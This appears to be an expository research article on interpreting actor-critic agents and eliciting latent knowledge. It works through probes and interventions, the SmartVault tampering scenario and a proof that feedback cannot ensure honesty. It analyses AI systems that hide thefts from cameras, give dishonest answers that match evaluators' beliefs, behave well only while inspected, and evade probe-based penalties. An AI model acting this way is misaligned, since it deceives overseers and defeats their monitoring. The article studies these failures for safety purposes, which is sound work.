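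Naderi and colleagues found that 69% of episodes ended with the agent walking into lava, and that the critic's forecast just before was negative in about 72% of those cases. They suggest that low forecasts affect the policy's behaviour. But PPO doesn't use the critic's forecast to choose actions, even if the actor and critic share layers.

The critic's forecast could still affect the policy through training. This game penalizes losing health but not dying in lava. If the critic forecasts a return of $-0.2$ and the agent steps into lava, the episode ends with no further reward and the advantage is $0-(-0.2)=+0.2$, so the update makes that step more likely. The trained policy could then walk into lava whenever its food is low, without representing any forecast.

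### Shared layers and correlated facts

If the actor and critic share a trunk, changing the trunk's features can change the action, so a researcher can test whether a fact found in the critic drives the policy. The researcher has to measure the effect at the policy head, since the policy and value heads may use different features.

Correlated facts are a further problem, whether or not the policy shares a network with the critic. In Pong, the ball's current height is usually correlated with its arrival height. Suppose the trunk stores them in two features, $z=(z_1,z_2)$, where $z_1$ is the current height and $z_2$ is the arrival height. The policy head computes its preference for moving up over moving down from $z_1$ alone, so the paddle follows the ball, and the critic head uses only $z_2$.

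A probe for the arrival height may put some weight on both features because both predict it. If its direction is $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$, a shift of one unit along $u$ gives

$$\Delta\log\frac{\pi(\text{up})}{\pi(\text{down})}=(1,0)\cdot u=0.6,\qquad \Delta V\propto(0,1)\cdot u=0.8.$$

The paddle becomes more likely to move up entirely because of the current height, but the researcher might mistake this for evidence that the policy anticipates the ball.

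A better intervention uses pairs of moments in which the ball is at the same height but travelling at different angles. Copying the features from one moment into the other (activation patching) changes the arrival height but not the current height. For this policy, patching would not change the preference between up and down. Because the angle also differs between the two moments, the researcher should use several combinations of angle and position that lead to the same arrival height.

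### Planning in a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, carried out most of these steps on a network that chooses actions. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Looking ahead helps because a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They tested whether the agent had learned to plan even though it has no built-in model of the game.

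Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never". Each of the network's three recurrent layers keeps the layout of the grid, with 32 activations for each square, so a probe that predicts one fact from a square's activations in one layer needs only 160 parameters. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

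The probes trained on the network's activations did far better than matching probes trained on the raw observation. Extending the probes to the eight neighbouring squares greatly improved the observation probes but barely helped the activation probes, so the network had evidently already gathered the information into the right square. The decoded plans also became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if the agent was still working them out.

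For the interventions, they built levels with a short route and a long route to the same goal. Normally the agent takes the short one. They used the probe's own weights to change its plan. If $w_k$ is the probe's weight vector for answer $k$, such as "down", they replaced the activations $g_{x,y}$ of a square with

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k.$$

The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size. They used 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

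| Layer | Agent takes the long route: probe vectors | Random vectors | Box takes the long route: probe vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

A control is necessary because even random vectors sent the agent the long way in about 30% of levels, with results that varied widely between sets of vectors. Some disturbances evidently push the agent off the short route regardless of what they represent. The probe vectors did much better, most clearly for boxes in the third layer. The agent also had to complete the whole puzzle, which would be hard if the vectors had merely disrupted its network.

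The decoded plans therefore affect what this agent does. But these plans are predictions of the agent's own moves, which are unusually close to a policy's output. A fact about the outside world may influence the action through many more steps, and only in some situations.

Similar experiments have worked on other networks that choose actions. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes one on the chess program Leela Chess Zero, whose policy network encodes the best move several turns ahead. In some positions, the program's choice depends on that information. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports an experiment that copied the memory of an agent that had settled on a solution into the same agent at the start of an episode. The agent then typically reached the solution in about 50 steps instead of 250.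 Randomising the few dimensions thought to carry the solution raised the number of steps back to about 250.

### When an intervention misleads

A probe's direction that gives good results in one network may not do so in another. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to give false answers to true-or-false questions. They split the model's activations into thousands of features and ranked them first by how closely they matched the probe's direction, then by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

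Deleting features that ranked highly both for the probe and for their effect on the answer changed the answer on 13% of statements with 16 features and on 27% with 54. Deleting an equal number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. Part of the gap between the first two groups comes from the selection method, because the first group was chosen for its effect on the answer. The gap was also smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when the features were ranked on one half of the data and deleted on the other. The safer conclusion is that the features with the most weight in a probe can be a poor guide to what the model uses.

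An intervention can also put a network into a state it never reaches in normal operation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common methods do this. Sometimes this doesn't affect the conclusion, but sometimes the network responds through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. Patching in activations recorded during normal operation reduces this risk, although combining parts of activations from two different moments can still produce a state that never occurs.

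Researchers should therefore decide in advance what would count as a failed experiment. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) set such a check for an attempt to steer a language model's reasoning towards a different answer. The attempt failed the check, so the paper draws no conclusion from it. In a later exploratory test, swapping activations greatly changed which answer the model mentioned next, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. A change in an agent's next action may also have no lasting effect, so it is worth recording both the action and the rest of the episode.

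An intervention that leaves the policy's behavior unchanged doesn't prove that the policy doesn't use the fact. The network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, or a later layer may recompute it from the input. The evidence is stronger if the researcher removes the fact from every layer, confirms that no probe can recover it, and still finds no change in behavior in situations where the fact should matter.

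### The four possible outcomes

The critic may or may not encode a fact, and the policy may or may not use it, in any combination. The examples below come mostly from tasks described earlier, and in each one the networks' inputs or training make the expected result clear.

| Critic encodes the fact? | Policy uses it? | Example | What the tests should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The direction of the sign in the corridor, when a policy learns to follow it entirely through a Q critic | Both probes succeed, and reversing the direction in the policy's activations reverses the turn |
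| Yes | No | The particle's velocity in the robot-learning task, which only the critic receives | The critic's probe succeeds, and the policy's does no better than a probe on its single image |
| No | Yes | Whether the agent has visited the priest in Heaven-Hell, when the critic receives only the current state | The critic's probe fails at the fork, the policy's succeeds, and changing the memory of the visit changes the choice of branch |
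| No | No | The colour of a wall that neither network's input shows or gives any clue to | Both probes do no better than guessing, and there is nothing to change |

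## What probing the critic could reveal about hidden facts

The facts that overseers most want to know are often ones the reward doesn't reflect, such as a theft in the SmartVault that is hidden by a false picture. Whether the critic is a good place to look for such a fact depends on how much the fact changes the return.

### The SmartVault with a policy and a critic

Suppose a policy operates the SmartVault and a separate V critic trains alongside it. Each day is one episode, and the reward at the end of the day is 1 if the camera shows a diamond and 0 otherwise. Both networks receive every sensor reading in the building, including many that people can't interpret.

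On some days the diamond is safe, and on others a thief has already taken it and a screen in front of the camera shows a picture of the diamond. The policy sends one command per hour. If the diamond is there, the policy has to operate the locks, or a thief will take it in full view of the camera. If the diamond is gone, the policy has to refresh the screen so that it doesn't go blank. The trained policy always sends the right command.

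The policy needs to distinguish the two kinds of day, because treating them alike would lose the reward on one of them. But V is 1 on both, so a critic that always outputs 1 makes no errors. The theft has the same role here as the sign's direction in the corridor.

Christiano and colleagues argue that their predictor must have registered the tampering, because it couldn't have predicted the footage correctly otherwise. That argument doesn't carry over to a V critic. The predictor receives a candidate sequence of actions, so it has to predict what the camera would show if nobody refreshed the screen. A V critic only forecasts the reward under the current policy, which always refreshes the screen.

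Their informal signs of knowledge also give different results for the two networks. One sign is that the best output depends on the fact, so the same output would have a very different loss if the fact were different. The policy's choice of command meets this condition, but the V critic's forecast doesn't.

### How much the fact has to change the return

Now suppose an inspector opens the vault on 20% of days, chosen at random, and sets the reward to 0 if the diamond is missing. V is still 1 when the diamond is safe, but it falls to 0.8 after a hidden theft. A critic that can't tell the two cases apart will therefore make larger errors.

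If hidden thefts occur on a share $p$ of days and change V by $\Delta$, a critic that ignores them does best by predicting the average. This adds

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta^2$$

to its mean squared error, assuming that nothing else the critic uses gives the theft away.

| Chance of inspection | V after a hidden theft | Extra error, thefts on half of days | Extra error, thefts on 1% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
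| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.000025 | 0.000001 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0.0025 |

Training pushes a V critic to encode a hidden fact only to the extent that the fact changes the expected return under the current policy. The benefit of encoding the fact depends on the square of that change, so halving the chance of inspection cuts the benefit to a quarter. Encoding a rare, well-hidden theft therefore improves the critic's predictions least, although this is the kind of theft the owners would most like to find.

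The difference can also disappear as the policy improves. If the policy learns to fool the inspector by putting a replica on the pedestal, V after a theft returns to 1. The critic may keep the feature it learned earlier, but its forecasts no longer depend on the theft.

Delay weakens the effect too. Suppose a theft carries a 20% chance of losing a reward of 1, but the loss comes 5,000 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.999, V falls by only 0.0013. A consequence that comes after the episode ends doesn't affect V.

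Even when $\Delta$ is large, the critic only has to represent something that separates the two cases. It could use the screen's power consumption, for example, without representing where the diamond is.

### Knowledge the policy never acts on

A policy may also know something that makes no difference to its behaviour. Two policies could send the same commands in every situation even though only one has learned to recognise the thief as a former employee. They would have the same V, because they earn the same returns, and the same Q, because Q depends only on the environment, the first action and what the policy does afterwards. No critic trained on these returns could show which policy recognises the thief.

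The critic could still encode the thief's identity to help predict the return. If former employees are more likely to set off an alarm, for instance, identity affects the return whether or not the policy encodes it.

A more worrying case is knowledge that the policy would act on only in circumstances that never arose in training. A policy might operate the locks faithfully while inspections continue, but let thieves in if inspections stop for a year. If inspections never stopped during training, this policy earned the same returns as a reliable one, and the critic had no data on what would happen if they did.

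Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar danger, a policy that behaves well in training but catastrophically once in use. They expect techniques that solve ELK to help, because both problems require training to favour an honest policy over another with the same loss. The critic's forecasts can't make training favour the honest policy, because both policies have the same value in every situation that training covers.

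### What makes the critic worth reading

Despite these limits, a critic's forecasts are useful because they are in units of reward, and researchers can check them against the returns that follow without labelling any hidden facts. If the forecast falls from 1 to 0.8 while the footage looks normal, the critic's input probably contains a sign of trouble that people can't see. Contributors to AI safety forums have similarly defended reading value functions as a source of clues about an agent's prospects rather than a full explanation of its behaviour.

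Many hidden problems eventually reduce the reward. The owners may be unable to see a failing lock, an overheating motor or a slow leak, but these may still make failure more likely. A critic trained on enough such failures could detect the warning signs earlier than a person would.

Q critics can sometimes reveal a fact without a probe. In the vault, a researcher could enter the command "operate the locks" into an accurate Q critic each hour. The output would be 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if the screen needs refreshing. This works only if the training data contained enough wrong commands for the critic to learn their results. The researcher also has to know what the commands do, and the owners of the original SmartVault don't understand its actuators.

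A shared trunk strengthens the case, because the policy computes the probed activations too. Some forum contributors go further and argue that the critic's gradients then give the policy all the information it needs about the reward. But the policy head may not use what the shared layers compute, so the causal tests described earlier would still be needed.

Comparing the critic with the policy can also show where to look for hidden facts. Suppose the critic forecasts 1 on two days with similar footage, but the policy refreshes the screen with 99% probability on one day and 1% on the other. The policy must be responding to some difference that the forecast doesn't reflect. Most such differences will be harmless, like the direction of the sign in the corridor, so the comparison would produce many false alarms.

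The comparison can also miss real disagreements. In the CoinRun experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the mismatch between critic and policy appeared when the researchers changed the level, so comparing the two only on training levels might have missed it.

### Making the reward register the fact

Overseers can change $\Delta$ by adding inspections or raising the penalty for detected thefts. A 1% chance of losing 20 points lowers V by 0.2, just as a 20% chance of losing 1 point does. But the rarer, larger penalty makes the variance of returns after a theft about 25 times as high (3.96 instead of 0.16), so the critic needs far more data to learn the difference.

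In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the policy much more likely to pursue it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a more systematic approach, which concentrates training on situations where the policy has high regret, meaning that it gets much less reward than the best possible policy would. The paper proves that training an agent to approximately maximise its average return can still teach it the wrong goal, whereas approximately minimising its worst-case regret can't. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary random variation, though they didn't always find the policy the theory requires.

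These methods need a reward that depends on the right fact in at least some situations. Without inspections, the policy that maintains the false picture earns the maximum of 1, so its regret is zero. Inspections help only if the inspector can recognise a theft, and they also train the policy to avoid getting caught. The hardest cases that Christiano and colleagues consider involve tampering that people couldn't detect even with help from other AI systems.

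### A low forecast doesn't mean the diamond is gone

Suppose hidden thefts occur on 1% of days, and on another 9% a storm brings a 20% chance of a power cut that would leave the camera dark. The critic forecasts 0.8 in both cases. The diamond is gone on only 10% of the days with that forecast.

The forecast can even rise after a theft. If there are no inspections and a real diamond has a 5% chance of visibly disappearing during the day, V is 0.95 when the diamond is safe. V is 1 when the diamond has been stolen and a false picture that never fails hides the theft. Tampering can earn more reward for the same reason, so overseers can't treat a high forecast as reassurance or assume that bad hidden facts lower it.

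A probe on the critic's activations might separate thefts from storms even when the critic's output doesn't. But the later layers may no longer distinguish the two, and training the probe requires labeled examples of each. An unsupervised probe needs no labels but can find the wrong feature, as when Dumas and colleagues' probe of a Pong policy picked out which side the ball was on instead of value.

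A researcher who only wants the forecast may be able to get it without the critic, by probing the network that chooses the actions, as Choi and colleagues did.

### A reporter attached to the critic

The natural next step would be to train a reporter on the critic's activations to answer "Is the diamond still there?" This reporter would face the same problem as one trained on the predictor, since both a direct translator and a human simulator could fit the training answers. If the critic doesn't encode the theft, a direct translator isn't possible.

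The critic also makes some wrong reporters especially easy to learn. In the vault, the reward depends on what the camera shows, so the critic must represent what people watching the footage would believe. A reporter could just repeat that belief, or it could answer "gone" whenever the forecast is below 0.5. The second rule fits the training examples perfectly if they contain only safe diamonds, with forecasts near 1, and obvious thefts, with forecasts near 0. But after a hidden theft with a 20% chance of inspection, the forecast is 0.8, so the reporter wrongly answers "still there".

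The problem may be worse for language models that learn from human approval. Christiano and colleagues point out that a predictor probably already models people, and that a human simulator could reuse this part of it. They don't focus on this possibility, because a reporter could also learn to simulate people from scratch. But a critic that forecasts a reward based on human judgements is especially likely to contain a model of those judgements that a human simulator could reuse.

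Better training examples would help. One proposal is for a trusted person to operate the vault, stage a theft that other observers wouldn't notice, and record what really happened. Researchers could use such examples to test probes on both the critic and the policy. This would at least show whether each network encodes the thefts that people can devise.

The proposal doesn't solve the general problem, though. Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter that reasons as well as possible using human concepts. This reporter would recognise every theft the operator could stage, but it could miss a theft that corrupts the camera's memory through a physical effect nobody understands.

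### Friedl et al. on training with feedback

These reporters all learn from people's judgements of their answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves that if such feedback depends only on a system's behaviour, it can't guarantee that the system is honest, even when every judgement in training is correct.

A causal influence diagram represents the environment as a graph whose nodes are facts, decisions and rewards, and whose arrows show what influences what. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the agent observes the fact before deciding. Developers also observe only some of the facts, and the rest are latent for them. The training reward can't depend directly on a latent fact, because the developers can't check it.

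An agent, in their definition, is a rule that supplies a policy for each possible change in the environment. It is robustly capable if that policy is always the best one available. An answer $y$ to a question about a fact $Y$ is honest if the agent's own model of the world makes it the most probable answer, given what the agent observes, $x$:

$$\Pr_A(Y=y\mid x)\ \ge\ \Pr_A(Y=y'\mid x)\quad\text{for every }y'.$$

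This definition of honest assertion leaves out degrees of belief. Under it, an agent that thinks there is a 30% chance that the diamond was stolen is honest if it answers "the diamond is still there", although most owners would want to know about that chance.

Friedl and colleagues first show why rewarding true answers looks promising. If an agent is capable enough and its observations settle the question, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. The difficulty arises when the evaluator, the person or system that marks the answers, can be wrong outside training. Applied to the vault, their argument compares an honest agent with an evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the evaluator believes. (This generalises the human simulator.)

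| Situation | Honest answer | Evaluator's belief | Reward for the honest agent | Reward for the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: diamond safe | There | There | 1 | 1 |
| Training: obvious theft | Gone | Gone | 1 | 1 |
| Later: hidden theft | Gone | There | 0 | 1 |

The two agents earn the same reward throughout training, so reward alone does not favor either one. If nothing else in the training strategy favors one of them, training may produce the simulator.

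The result is worse if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. Suppose the evaluator always thinks the diamond is gone when the lens fogs up. An agent that can detect the fog then gets more reward by agreeing with the mistake, so every robustly capable agent is dishonest in that situation. Random mistakes needn't have this effect. If the evaluator errs unpredictably on 10% of days, the true answer is still the best guess about what it will accept.

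### What the proof leaves open

The proof's central assumption is indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define partly in terms of what developers know. As far as developers can tell, training might produce either agent. The proof therefore shows that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and one might favour honesty. Christiano and colleagues explored penalties on reporters to try to create such a preference.

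Other assumptions make the problem easier than it would be in practice. The agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, every question refers clearly to one of them, and the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world. The result about learnable mistakes also assumes that an answer can affect the reward only directly, not by changing something else the reward depends on. This would fail if, for example, the owners changed the locks after hearing the answer and the change affected what the camera later showed.

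The two agents in the proof give identical answers throughout training, so no score based on those answers can distinguish them. Access to the network's internals is relevant because the agents' computations may still differ. The simulator has a correct model of the world, so a probe might find "the diamond is gone" in its activations when its answer is "still there". Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work use interpretability methods to provide feedback.

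Their framework has a single agent with one model of the world and no separate critic, so it doesn't specify which network to read. It defines honesty by the beliefs of the system that gives the answers, which in an actor-critic agent is the policy. A V critic wouldn't distinguish the two agents in training, since V is 1 for both. If the critic continued training with the same evaluator after hidden thefts began, it would correctly forecast 1 for the simulator and 0 for the honest agent. Using this forecast as a test of honesty would therefore select the simulator.

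Training the policy against a probe on the critic would have a further weakness. Suppose developers penalize the policy whenever the probe detects a theft. The policy can't directly alter a separate critic's activations, but its actions determine which situations the critic evaluates. It could avoid the penalty by protecting the diamond or by hiding thefts in a way the probe doesn't detect.
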